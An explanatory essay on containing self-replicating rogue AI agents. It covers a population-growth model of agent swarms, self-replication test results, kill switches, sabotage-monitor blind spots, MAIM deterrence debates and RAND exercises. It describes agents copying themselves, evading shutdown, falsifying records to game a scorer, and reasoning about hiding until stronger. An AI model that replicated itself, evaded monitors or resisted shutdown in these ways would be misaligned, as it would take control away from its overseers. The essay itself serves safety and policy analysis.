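*Ecology of AI Agents* (Crawley and Tanaka, 2026) adapts a model from population biology to show what decides this race. The population is made up of running AI systems that can help add more. It includes existing agents that others recruit, like those that joined the attack on Hugging Face, but not stored copies of the weights or hijacked computers with no agent working on them.

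Suppose N agents work together on one attempt to get the machines or accounts that new agents would need. The attempt takes a time τ (tau) and succeeds with probability p(N), which depends on how many agents take part. If it succeeds, each agent adds κ (kappa) new ones on average. Meanwhile the population loses a share μ (mu) of its members, because defenders shut them down or they run out of money for compute. On average, the attempt adds κp(N)N agents and the population loses μN, so it changes at the rate

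dN/dt = N(κp(N) − μ) / τ.

The population grows when κp(N) is greater than μ and shrinks when it is smaller. Suppose there are 100 agents, each success adds one more (κ = 1), and defenders remove 20 agents during the attempt (μ = 0.2). With a 10% chance of success, the agents add 10 on average, too few to replace the 20 lost. With a 30% chance, they add 30 on average, and the population grows.

If the agents work alone, each has the same chance of success however many others there are, so the population's size doesn't affect whether it grows or shrinks. Cooperation changes this because a larger group can search more widely and share what it finds. A small group may then shrink while a large group of identical agents grows. Ecologists call this a strong Allee effect, after Warder Allee, who reported with a colleague in 1932 that goldfish survived longer in a group than alone.

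To estimate how quickly p rises with numbers, Crawley and Tanaka treat the task as a search through branching possibilities. Going one level deeper multiplies the work by a fixed factor and solves a fixed share of the cases that had failed until then. They assume that the useful work a population can do is proportional to its size. If a test group of n agents succeeds with probability s, a population of N then succeeds with probability

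p(N) = 1 − (1 − s)(n/N)^β,

where β (beta) measures how quickly extra agents reduce the chance of failure. The critical population size, M, is the size at which κp(N) equals μ. Solving for it gives

M = n × ((1 − s) / (1 − μ/κ))^(1/β).

In the paper's example, a company tests 16 agents, which succeed 10% of the time. They need a 20% success rate to replace their losses (μ/κ = 0.20), and β is 0.035. The critical size is then 16 × (0.9/0.8)^(1/0.035), or about 463. The 16 tested agents would therefore die out, but 500 equally capable agents would multiply.

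Small changes in μ/κ or in the test group's success rate can change the critical size greatly. Crawley and Tanaka's formula gives the following results, which they do not work out themselves. If defenders raised μ/κ from 0.20 to 0.25, the critical size would rise from 463 to about 2,900. If a better model instead raised the test group's success rate from 10% to 15%, the critical size would fall to about 90. The critical size is so sensitive because β is small. Doubling the group from 16 to 32 raises its chance of success only from 10% to about 12%, so making up a modest shortfall takes many doublings.

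Hardening systems in advance also helps defenders by slowing each attempt. If defenders remove 5% of the agents every day, a population loses about 19% of its members during a four-day attempt and about 23% during a five-day one. With κ at 1 and the other numbers as before, the extra day raises the critical size from about 280 to about 1,200.

### How far to trust the threshold

Nobody has measured the critical size of a real population of agents. The closest public data are OpenAI's results for groups of 1, 4 and 16 agents on a test of exploiting known software flaws. Crawley and Tanaka fitted their curve to these results and found values of β between 0.025 and 0.069, depending on how much the model reasoned. In their example, that range would put the critical size between about 90 and 1,800. Each fit uses only three data points, and exploiting a flaw is only part of what an agent must do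 to add another agent to the population.

The model assumes that agents never run short of machines to take over and that defenders find the same share of a large population as of a small one. Both assumptions probably favour the agents, since a larger population should be easier to notice. The model also tracks averages, so it leaves out luck. A group of 16 agents with a 10% chance of success will usually shrink, but it could succeed several times in a row and cross the threshold.

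Coordination may be harder than the basic model assumes. If useful work grows more slowly than the number of agents, the critical size in the example could be about 1,700 instead of 463. If the agents all depend on one crowded message channel, their total work might level off, and with a low enough β no population would grow. If they get in one another's way, there could also be an upper limit on the size of a population that can grow. In one version of the example, only populations between about 760 and 2,600 grow. The agents in the July incident sometimes overwrote one another's work, but they could have split into smaller groups if crowding had become a serious problem.

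Crawley and Tanaka conclude that a safe result from testing a few agents does not show that thousands would be safe. They want developers to increase the number of cooperating agents gradually, measure how their hacking ability grows, and re-estimate the critical size for each new model. OpenAI ran about 10,000 agents together on the Navier–Stokes problem, over 600 times as many as in its largest published group test of hacking.

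### How often models copy themselves in tests

*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) directly measured one part of this model, the chance that an agent succeeds in setting up another. Models were told to break into a deliberately vulnerable machine and install a working copy of an AI model there. Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, succeeded in 6% of runs. Opus 4.5, released that November, succeeded in 16%, and Opus 4.6, released the following February, in 81%. OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 never succeeded, but GPT-5.4 did in 33% of runs. Two open models from the Chinese company Alibaba, Qwen3.5-122B and the smaller Qwen3.6-27B, succeeded in 19% and 33%.

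These rates exclude runs in which the model refused (46 of 82 for GPT-5.4 and 4 of 40 for Opus 4.6). The targets were easy, each with one simple weakness and no defences. The Claude and GPT models could not copy themselves because they had no access to their own weights, so they installed Qwen3.5-122B instead. Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81% of those runs, but the agent it installed would have had Qwen's much lower chance of spreading further. When copies of Qwen tried to copy themselves again on different targets, they succeeded 9% of the time at the second step and 6% at the third.

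Under the growth condition, agents that work alone, succeed 19% of the time and add one agent per success will die out if defenders remove more than 19% of them during each attempt. If an attempt takes a few hours, defenders would have to find and remove about a fifth of all the agents every few hours. At an 81% success rate, they would have to remove more than four fifths. Success rates should be lower against real targets, but nobody has published figures showing how much lower.

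Launching a copy is also easier than keeping it running. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* includes a test in which a model had to keep a service available while an automatic process kept shutting parts of it down. In 14 of the 21 configurations tested, the model launched new copies in more than half of its runs. The model moved the service out of the process's reach in only seven configurations, and in those it did so in 10% to 70% of runs. Several capable models kept adding copies where the process was deleting them. Most of these models are now at least a year old.

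Other reviews are similarly cautious. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) found that several of the skills needed for replication were improving, but only in controlled and simplified environments. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 19 studies and rated the evidence for autonomous replication "speculative", the weakest rating on its scale, because the two studies on the subject had conflicting results. The rating describes the quality of the evidence, not the likelihood of replication. The review also covers systems only up to mid-2025, before most of the rise that Air and colleagues measured. Uuk and colleagues add that researchers may never be able to test the most dangerous abilities realistically, because no responsible researcher would release a replicating agent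 onto the internet.

Most recently, Anthropic researchers Zhou and Freeman (2026) reported in October, in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, that much smaller models may be only months from being able to copy themselves across cheap household devices, such as television boxes. Today's small models can do many of the steps separately but make mistakes when combining them. GLM-5.2, the open model that helped Hugging Face's investigators, and stronger models can already complete the whole sequence in simplified tests. Zhou and Freeman expect small models to match these models by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate.

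A population of this kind might take days to double, and each agent could do little because it would run on weak hardware. But if the population doubled every three days, it would grow about a thousandfold in a month. It would also have no central point to shut off. Cloud providers could not stop it by closing an account, and it might be running on the devices of millions of people who did not know about the infection.

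### What each measure changes

Crawley and Tanaka's model offers a way to compare measures, by asking which part of the growth condition each one affects.

| Measure | Effect in the model |
|---|---|
| Switching off machines or cancelling accounts as defenders find them | Raises μ, the share of agents lost |
| Fixing flaws and checking who is renting machines | Lowers p, the chance of success |
| Limiting how much compute one account or password gives access to | Lowers κ, the number of agents each success adds |
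| Cutting the channels that agents use to share discoveries | Lowers β, the gain from working together |
| Deleting many agents in one operation | Lowers N once and changes nothing else |

The population can recover even after defenders delete many agents at once. Suppose 10,000 agents are running and the critical size is 463, as in the example. If defenders delete 90% of them, the remaining 1,000 still exceed the critical size, so their numbers start to rise again. But if defenders also raise the share they remove during each attempt from 20% to 25%, the critical size becomes about 2,900, and the remaining 1,000 dwindle.

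Defenders have to sustain the higher removal rate. If they returned to the earlier rate when 800 agents were left, the threshold would drop back to 463 and the population would grow again. Even a population below the threshold can recover if defenders stop removing agents altogether, because μ may then fall almost to zero.

Many real measures affect several terms. When Hugging Face cancelled stolen passwords, it removed agents that were using them and made further break-ins harder. Cutting a country's network connections would stop agents there from reaching new machines abroad and from learning what other agents had discovered. But defenders would also have more trouble finding the agents and coordinating their removal, which could lower μ.

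### Three measures with global reach

If the agents have already spread worldwide and other governments have not agreed on a response, one country might consider acting alone. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a RAND paper, examines three options the United States might use at short notice. All are last resorts against an AI that threatens humanity or the government's survival.

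A nuclear weapon detonated high above the atmosphere produces an electromagnetic pulse that can damage electronics and power grids below. Near its strongest, the pulse could induce 500 volts in an antenna one centimetre long. But only about 100,000 square kilometres beneath each explosion would experience more than three quarters of the peak strength. Covering the contiguous United States at that level would take roughly 50 to 100 detonations, and covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150. The detonations would also have to be spaced out because the atmosphere needs time to recover between them.

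It is very uncertain whether the pulse would destroy the right machines. A windowless building with metal walls weakens it about tenfold, and large data centres may well have similar protection. Damage to power lines might hurt the AI more than damage to its chips, but people need electricity too. If the AI had shielded robots or could restore itself from backups, the attack might leave it better off than its opponents. The attack would also look exactly like a first strike to other nuclear powers, which might retaliate. In the growth model, the pulse would delete many agents in one operation but leave people much less able to remove the survivors.

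**Internet shutdown.** The internet cannot be shut down from a single place. Stopping the system that directs traffic between networks would require control of most of the large companies that form the internet's backbone, many of them outside the United States. The system that translates website names into numerical addresses would probably be easier to shut down, because only 12 organisations run its central servers, nine in the United States and the others in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan. But many networks keep local copies of the addresses, which would continue to work for about a day, and an AI could use the numerical addresses directly.

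Physically cutting connections would be more reliable but far slower. Networks meet at more than 1,000 exchange points, and more than 600 undersea cables are in use or planned. Vermeer estimates that disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchange points and some key groups of cables would disrupt most traffic. Satellites, private cables and connections within countries would remain.

A partial shutdown of the internet could still lower the agents' chance of success and the benefit they get from cooperation. It would not remove the agents already running, so people would have to remove them without the internet. The shutdown would also interrupt payments, public safety services and the control of industrial plants.

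**Special-purpose AI.** Vermeer considers two kinds of program that could spread through computers as the rogue AI does. "Digital vermin" would occupy computing resources so that the AI could not use them, which would lower κ. A "hunter/killer" AI would find copies and delete them, which would raise μ. Both would cause less physical damage than the other options, but neither exists. To keep up with the rogue AI, the hunter might need as much independence, and people could then lose control of it too. Its important advantage is that governments could give it whole data centres, while the rogue AI would have to take over each machine itself.

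Vermeer thinks the AI tools are more promising than the other two options, but concludes that even all three together would not be a reliable solution. Vermeer recommends preventing such a crisis and planning with other countries before one begins.

That conclusion applies to a narrow and unusually difficult case. Vermeer chose options that could work worldwide, quickly and without other countries' help, which excluded local measures such as cutting power to a data centre or isolating part of a network. The paper suggests that local measures would probably be better where the targets are known. They also raise μ without crippling everyone else. A rogue agent that needs advanced chips can run in only a limited number of places, so coordinated local action might defeat it even if no global weapon would. Local action would be much less effective against small models on household devices.

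### Accidents, adversaries and safe recovery

Gruetzemacher's framework for loss-of-control incidents includes local measures and matches the response to the kind of incident and its severity. For accidents, it relies on automatic circuit breakers, which separate the systems so that engineers can investigate before reconnecting them. A breaker that fails should disconnect the system instead of leaving it running.

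Gruetzemacher recommends escalating in steps against an adversary, with more senior officials authorising the more damaging steps. Each step stays in force until someone verifies that the threat is gone.

The framework sorts measures into three classes:

- **Class 0** barely affects critical infrastructure. Defenders might watch more closely, isolate particular systems or shut down a single data centre.
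- **Class 1** restricts infrastructure more widely, for example by closing cloud regions, cutting network links or disabling robots.
- **Class 2** shuts down power and production on a large scale. It could interrupt medical care, food and water for billions of people, so it makes sense only if the alternative is the permanent loss of human control.

Gruetzemacher proposes using a class of measures once the incident has caused more damage than, roughly, the measures themselves would. With a growing agent, officials would have to count the damage they expect as well as the damage already done. An agent that has stolen a few million dollars may not seem to justify closing a cloud region, but if it is above its critical size and doubling every week, officials who wait four weeks would face 16 times as many agents.

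The best response also depends on how capable the agent is and how far it has spread. A very capable agent that has just escaped may still depend on a few identifiable machines, so targeted measures could work for a short period. Weaker agents in a swarm may each be easy to remove, but together they are hard to eradicate because they are widespread and keep replacing one another. Class 1 measures assume that authorities can reach the infrastructure the agents use, which might not be true of a swarm on consumer devices.

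Responders may struggle to tell an accident from an adversary in time. In July, OpenAI rebuilt its software service as if repairing a fault, but the agents, which were only optimizing for a better test score, worked around the repair as an adversary would. When responders are unsure, preparing for an adversary is probably safer, at least while the extra precautions have little downside.

Removing the threat before restoring services matters because any surviving copies can spread again, which is also why a one-time deletion can fail. When networks and data centres return to normal, μ falls and the agents' opportunities increase. Some copies may also have stayed inactive on unchecked devices, waiting for restrictions to end. Crawley and Tanaka's population includes only running copies, so it could appear to have died out while still able to return.

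Gruetzemacher suggests bringing systems back in a restricted "safe mode" for checks and restoring services in stages, such as returning electricity while networks stay disconnected. Replacing the affected network and computing equipment would give almost complete confidence that the agents are gone, but at enormous cost. The hunter/killer AI might be more useful at this stage than during the first response, when cutting off power or connections works faster.

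All this takes time, and a long shutdown could do more harm than the agent did. The framework therefore calls for preparing supplies of food, medicine and power in advance so that people can survive the response. It doesn't explain how countries would coordinate, although Gruetzemacher acknowledges that no country could contain a widely distributed AI without cooperating with others or violating their sovereignty. It also doesn't define precise boundaries between the classes, so officials could still spend the first days of an emergency arguing about which one applied.

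### The switches companies are building

Companies have focused on stopping agents that still run inside their own systems. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*, a September 2026 article on these efforts, reported that OpenAI was working towards "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues", beyond the alerts and staff checks it introduced after the July attack.

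Anthropic had put more effort into testing whether its AI monitors could spot sabotage at all. In tests described in its report on Claude Opus 4.6, the company ran its monitor ten times on each of 40 simulated attacks. The monitor missed 20 of the attacks every time and caught only eight every time. This suggests that it could not detect certain kinds of attack, and was not just unreliable in general. With an independent 30% chance of catching each attack on each run, it should have missed only about one of the 40 all ten times. Running the same monitor more often would therefore help little against the attacks it always missed. METR also spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's system and found several previously unknown weaknesses, some of which the company has since fixed.

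MuleSoft, part of the software company Salesforce, sells a product called Agent Kill Switch. An operator can use it to stop one request, one session, one agent or a company's entire account, and it blocks the credentials the agent needs to continue. Stopping a single agent causes little disruption, so an operator could do it on weak evidence to give staff time to investigate. The company says the stop holds even if the agent tries to evade it. But an agent running on stolen machines with stolen passwords would not be using an account that the product controls.

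A switch built into the chips could reach further. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, proposed that advanced AI chips run only with a valid operating licence. Letting the licence lapse would stop the chip, wherever it was and whoever had taken control of it. According to Axios, versions of the technology already exist, but the think tank says they would need to be much harder to bypass, and countries with access to such chips would have to agree to build the mechanism into all of them. Chips sold before then would still run without a licence, as would the cheap processors in household devices.

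## Whether a threat to stop a runaway project is credible

Even if governments never agree to build an off switch into every chip, a government that feared a rival's AI project could threaten to disable it by force, at least while the AI was running in data centres the rival owned. The machines would be much easier to find then than after an escape, but their owner might be a nuclear power that wanted the project to continue.

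### Mutual assured AI malfunction

In 2025, the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology executive Alexandr Wang gave the best-known account of such a threat. They called it "mutual assured AI malfunction" (MAIM), after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They expected great powers to sabotage a rival's AI project before it could produce a superintelligence. They argued that if every state knew this, the threat would deter them all from racing ahead.

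On their account, a rival's superintelligence would threaten other states whether or not the rival could control it. A rival that could control it might gain new weapons or even a way to disarm nuclear forces. If the rival could not control it, the AI itself would endanger everyone. A promise to use the AI only peacefully would not reassure anyone, because of the commitment problem.

Sabotage would escalate in steps. A state might begin by spying on the project and secretly interfering with training runs, then move to open cyberattacks, physical attacks on data centres and their power supply, and finally attacks on targets unrelated to AI. Each step would give the rival a chance to back down. The threat is mainly meant to deter an "intelligence recursion", in which AIs carry out AI research entirely on their own.

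Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, argue that the conditions for a credible threat already exist. Advanced AI needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centres too large and hot to put underground easily. Well-funded spies can see what most AI companies are doing because the companies' security is lax, and powerful states could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. Intelligence agencies and military hackers would also readily study a rival's technology and prepare attacks on it.

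The comparison with nuclear weapons is loose. Under nuclear deterrence, states threaten to retaliate after an attack, while under MAIM they threaten to attack a state that has so far only done research. Hendrycks and Khoja accept this difference and hope that MAIM will hold off dangerous projects for some years, until states can verify what their rivals are doing.

### What the threat needs

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which favours halting work on superintelligence, tested the idea against the general theory of deterrence. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) has a checklist of seven conditions, most of which come down to four requirements:

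- **The danger is visible.** The state making the threat can tell when its rival has crossed the line.
- **The line is known.** Both sides understand what would trigger an attack, and the rival cannot become dominant without doing it.
- **The means work.** An attack would stop the project or cost the rival more than the project is worth.
- **Acting costs less than waiting.** The state would rather attack than let the project continue, and its rival believes this.

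The rival's leaders must also respond to incentives, though they need not be perfectly rational. Critics doubt that MAIM meets any of the four requirements.

### Seeing the danger and drawing a line

Satellite photographs of data centres do not show improvements in software. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, cite an estimate that the computation needed to train an AI to a given level falls threefold each year. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut it about sevenfold. Developers can also improve a model considerably after training it, and often cannot predict what their next one will be able to do. Even with Anthropic's cooperation, METR could give only a wide range for the recent speed-up in the company's progress, and a foreign spy agency would probably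 know less.

Hendrycks and his co-authors suggest that the threat of sabotage would give states the leverage to demand inspections. MIRI finds this circular, because a state would need the inspections to know when to carry out its threat.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. That is true, but it does not make the threat more credible. Their point about lax security is a better answer, but security may not stay lax. Companies need to tighten it to keep their models from being stolen or escaping, and the same measures would keep out foreign spies.

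There is also no obvious moment to attack. If a rival automated another 5% of its research each month, it would finish in 20 months, and no single month's progress would look worth a war. Deterrence theorists call this salami slicing. Google DeepMind's conflicting statements in late 2026 about whether AI was speeding up its own progress show how unclear the threshold could be.

The reply is that a threat can still deter even if it is vague about what would trigger it. American generals have indicated that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, without saying how destructive it would have to be, and no rival has taken down the US power grid. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney's review of the debate, gives the example of Russian aircraft near NATO countries. Russia does not know exactly what would get one shot down, and the uncertainty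 makes it more careful. In both cases, though, everyone would recognise a serious violation, whereas it would be much harder to tell when AIs had taken over the last important part of AI research.

The critic David Abecassis thinks an intelligence recursion could finish in days or weeks, too quickly to serve as a warning. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that it takes months to years in most projections. Even if they are right, states could lose much of that time arguing about whether the recursion had begun.

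### Whether sabotage would work, and what would follow

Developers save copies of a model as they train it, so they can usually go back to an earlier copy if someone corrupts a training run. Destroying the hardware is also hard. MIRI notes that Stuxnet, which damaged Iran's nuclear equipment, probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have. In exercises that MIRI's analyst had seen, the United States and China often sabotaged each other's projects, and both projects continued at a slower pace. In a RAND essay, *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr argues that neither country could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other without using nuclear weapons.

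In the timing model, a single attack might gain little time. Destroying three quarters of a project's strength sets it back by two doublings, or two months if it doubles every month. Blocking its supply of new chips might gain more, because that would also slow its later growth.

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that MAIM can be useful even if it doesn't stop a project. A rival would have to spend money on protecting its data centres, and the threat might steer it away from the riskiest methods. If the rival ignored repeated warnings, other states would learn something about its intentions. Delaney adds that an attacker could leave the rival's armed forces unsure whether to trust their own AI by planting hidden code in a model, or just by claiming to have done so.

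These are real benefits, but a delay helps only if someone uses it to catch up, negotiate or make AI safer. The threat of sabotage may also give a state little incentive to stop. Iskander Rehman and other RAND researchers pointed out that a state loses about as much by giving up a project as by having it sabotaged. If it has nothing else to lose, it may as well continue and hope to avoid sabotage. The attacker would then have to threaten other things the state values, and MIRI considers that far more likely to lead to war.

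The state running the project can make threats too. Wildeford and Delaney note in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that the 2018 US nuclear policy allowed a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Chinese leaders might therefore prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war. Mazarr adds that a state that expects to finish its superintelligence before anyone can attack has little reason to stop.

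Defenders of MAIM reply that states would start with small attacks, and that sabotage can deter even if nobody can prove who was responsible. But Hendrycks and Khoja also want states to use early attacks to warn a rival that it has crossed a line, which won't work if the attack looks like an accident or the work of some other country. They also concede that a state with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might choose preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their best models.

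Treating the United States as the leader, Delaney roughly estimates a 70% chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence. If so, Delaney gives a 60% chance that China would delay American AI by at least six months through sabotage, and then a 60% chance that the United States would back down. The chance of all three is about 25%. These are one analyst's guesses, and raising each by ten percentage points would raise the result to 39%.

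### Deciding on uncertain evidence

Suppose a state thinks there is a probability p that its rival is about to gain a decisive advantage, which would cost the state L. An attack costs E, including the expected damage from retaliation, and has a probability s of stopping a dangerous project. Waiting has an expected cost of pL. Attacking has an expected cost of

E + p(1 − s)L,

so attacking is better than waiting if p is greater than E/(sL).

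Let L be 100. A missile strike costs 20 and works half the time, so it is better than waiting if p is above 40%. A cyberattack costs 5 and works a fifth of the time, so it is better than waiting if p is above 25%. The state initially puts p at 10%. Its spies raise the alarm on 80% of dangerous projects and 20% of harmless ones. One alarm lifts p to 31%, and a second, independent one lifts it to 64%.

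| Evidence | Chance of danger | Cost of waiting | Cost of cyberattack | Cost of missile strike |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No alarm | 10% | 10 | 13 | 25 |
| One alarm | 31% | 31 | 30 | 35 |
| Two alarms | 64% | 64 | 56 | 52 |

The state should wait at first, use a cyberattack after one alarm, and launch missiles after two. It escalates in steps because a less drastic attack is worth making on weaker evidence. But if it launches missiles after two alarms, it still has a 36% chance of starting a war over a harmless project.

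Gathering evidence also takes time, during which the rival may spread out its data centres. If it does so before the second alarm, and a strike then works only 30% of the time, the expected loss from striking is about 65. Striking is then no better than waiting, even though the state now has good evidence.

The prospect of retaliation can make the threat not credible. If retaliation would raise the loss from a missile strike from 20 to 60, the strike has an expected loss of 110 even when the state is certain of the danger, compared with 100 for waiting. A rival that knows this can continue safely if it can convince the state that it would retaliate.

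The result depends heavily on L, which nobody can measure. Doubling it to 200 lowers the threshold for a missile strike from 40% to 20%, so a single alarm would be enough to justify one. A similar pattern appeared in RAND's Two Moonshots exercise, about a race with China to build human-level AI. Participants who thought the first country to succeed would gain a lasting advantage favoured a more aggressive response that would have bypassed the government's usual procedures (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025, *Infinite Potential*). Mazarr and two colleagues feared that rivals watching each other this closely would end up in a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

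### Alternatives to threatening sabotage

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) uses the logic of MAIM to argue against racing at all. People who want the United States to race assume that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that states understand this. On those assumptions, rivals have good reason to attack the project before it succeeds. A state could race without provoking an attack only if its rivals did not understand the stakes, could not find the project, or thought they might win.

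They conclude that states face a trust dilemma, in which each would rather hold back as long as the others do, and not a prisoner's dilemma, in which each would race whatever the others did. Suppose mutual restraint is worth 4 to a state, racing alone 3, racing together 2 and holding back alone 0. If the state thinks its rival will hold back with probability q, the expected value of restraint is 4q and that of racing is 3q + 2(1 − q), or 2 + q. It should therefore hold back if q is above two thirds. Inspections could give it that much confidence without anyone threatening an attack.

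The leading AI companies build their most capable systems with much the same staff, chips and methods as the products they sell. It now seems doubtful, then, that a superintelligence project would look very different from civilian AI. Katzke and Futerman expect inspections to work because of that difference.

MIRI's governance team would intervene much earlier, by controlling chips. Under the agreement Scher and colleagues drafted, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs over 10²⁴ operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need approval and monitoring. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility. Countries that broke the rules would face diplomatic pressure, then sanctions, and eventually action to disrupt their projects.

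Large collections of chips are easier to observe than research, but better software would gradually make the limits on computation ineffective. If the computation needed for a given ability falls to a third each year, work that once took 10²⁴ operations would take fewer than 10²² after a little over four years, and would need no approval. The agreement therefore restricts some AI research as well. Scher and colleagues think that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do this research, so governments could check on them through interviews, whistleblowers and spying.

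They believed the plan would have been technically sufficient in 2025 but that delay could undermine it. If someone had already trained an AI that could automate much of AI research, the coalition would also have to control how people used existing models. METR's findings at Anthropic suggest that such an AI was close by late 2026, if it did not already exist.

MIRI thinks some governments and companies want superintelligence too much for threats to deter them, so the coalition would have to make building it impossible. MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) compares the plan to a wartime alliance. Athens fought beside Sparta against Persia, the Western powers fought beside the Soviet Union, and China's Nationalists and Communists suspended a civil war to resist Japan. These examples show that bitter rivals can unite against a common danger, but they include only alliances that formed. Qin's rivals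 faced an equally obvious danger and failed to hold together. A disputed forecast about AI is also easier to dismiss than an army at the border.

A 2026 proposal would spread the power to intervene among many states. An international body would gather most advanced chips at a few monitored sites far from cities. A minority of member states, perhaps 30%, could switch the chips off remotely, so a great power could not veto a shutdown of its own project. States with suitable weapons could still attack the sites if the body came under hostile control. France, Britain and other European countries could start the process by warning that they might intervene against dangerous projects, while leaving the threshold vague.

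Under this arrangement, a rogue agent outside the sites would have far less compute than its opponents, but one that took over the sites from inside would begin with most of the world's advanced chips. The plan also carries much of MAIM's risk while states are setting it up, because the European warnings would be credible only if those countries were prepared to risk confronting a stronger nuclear power.

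Some RAND researchers would rather make an attack pointless. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter rivals' AI-enabled weapons, instead of trying to win the race or slow it down. Mazarr would also add a mutual promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and would spread out and protect data centres so that neither side could expect a first strike to succeed. Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive gradually and unevenly, so that no single moment would give one country complete dominance.

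Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) depends on data centres staying vulnerable, while riding out the transition requires protecting them. Protection makes war between states less likely if progress is gradual. But it could make a loss of control worse, because a fortified and scattered network would also be harder for outsiders to shut down if an AI took it over. The owner would therefore need its own reliable way to switch the network off.

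MAIM and MIRI's coalition have more in common than their supporters' argument suggests. MIRI accepts deterrence if the line that triggers it is early and easy to monitor, and Hendrycks and Khoja hope that threats will lead to inspections and agreements. Others doubt that traditional treaties would suit this technology at all. Some contributors to *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues) suggest new arrangements instead, such as an "AI cartel" to separate military from civilian uses.

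### RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise

A coalition against an AI also has to know that its opponent is an AI. RAND explored this in an exercise called Robot Insurgency, which it ran four times over two months starting in spring 2025, with different participants each time. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes the results. The 50 participants played members of a US National Security Council committee advising the president. Seventeen were current or former government officials, and the rest were analysts.

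The exercise began with a huge cyberattack on driverless vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. It had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, similar attacks were happening around the world, and nobody knew who was responsible. In the second round, set a week later, participants learned that AI agents had acted on their own and were spreading through computer systems worldwide and taking control of factories. The agents did not communicate, and nobody knew their goals.

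The right response depended on who was behind the attack. If it was China, participants considered it an act of war and wanted to prepare for Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If it was terrorists, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If it was a rogue AI, they needed China's help immediately to lock down networks. These responses conflicted, because the United States could hardly mobilise against China while asking for its close cooperation.

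Participants found some measures that made sense no matter who was responsible. They could strengthen the defences of vital infrastructure and military communications, isolate data centres that might be compromised, and plan how to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. But they doubted that the government could shut down particular systems on short notice. It would need help from the companies that made and ran those systems, some of which were foreign, and participants did not have a good list of what to unplug first. Many thought an effective response might be nearly impossible by the second round, because the agents had already spread so far.

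The exercise shows what American officials and analysts would want to know in a crisis, rather than how a real one would end. Everyone played for the American side, so nobody tested whether China would have believed a request for help. After a week, the organisers also told participants who was responsible. Finding out could take longer in reality, as it did after the Hugging Face intrusion. An agent could also plant evidence implicating a foreign government, and gain time while its opponents prepared to fight one another.

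This makes some preparations that take little effort look worthwhile even to people who disagree about MAIM. Governments could agree in advance on how to share evidence of a rogue AI and on which first steps to take before they know who caused an attack. A hotline could let two rivals isolate the same data centres while they investigated, though it would not remove suspicion between them.

### Threatening the AI itself

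MAIM is meant to deter the governments and companies that build AI. The AI itself might also fear containment, if being deleted, retrained or cut off from its machines would stop it from achieving its aims. A credible threat could then persuade the AI to obey, but it could also lead the AI to act before defences improved, or to hide until it was stronger.

Suppose an agent can act now, wait, or obey, and it values complete success at 100 and failure at 0. If it acts now, it has a 10% chance of success. If it waits, its chance rises to 60%, provided nobody detects or replaces it first. If it obeys, it achieves a small part of what it wants with no risk.

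| The agent's situation | Value of obeying | Value of acting now | Value of hiding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% risk of detection or replacement | 20 | 10 | 54 |
| 90% risk of detection or replacement | 20 | 10 | 6 |
| 90% risk, and obeying achieves little | 5 | 10 | 6 |

In the first case the agent hides, because waiting is fairly safe. In the second it obeys, because waiting is dangerous and obeying is worth more than a 10% chance of success. In the third it acts at once, because it expects to lose its chance soon and gains little by obeying. Better monitoring alone can therefore lead an agent to attack when it would otherwise have hidden.

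Defenders can change the outcome in the third case by making success less likely both now and later. If the agent's chances fell to 2% now and 30% later, acting would be worth 2 and hiding 3, so it would obey. Announcing defences that will be ready only next year gives the agent even more reason to act first, because they reduce the value of hiding but leave an immediate attempt with its 10% chance.

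All this assumes that the agent understands the threat and cares about the consequences. The agents that broke into Hugging Face responded to the prospect of being failed for cheating by studying the scorer and falsifying records instead of stopping. A lockout could hardly deter an agent that mistook it for an overloaded service. Some agents also took risks because they thought they had already failed. An agent with larger aims than a test score could be just as hard to deter if it had nothing left to lose.

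People could give an agent something to lose by letting it achieve a harmless part of what it wants as long as it obeys. But the agent would have to believe the arrangement would last. This reverses the usual commitment problem, because the developers can retrain or delete the agent while it is weak, whatever they have promised.
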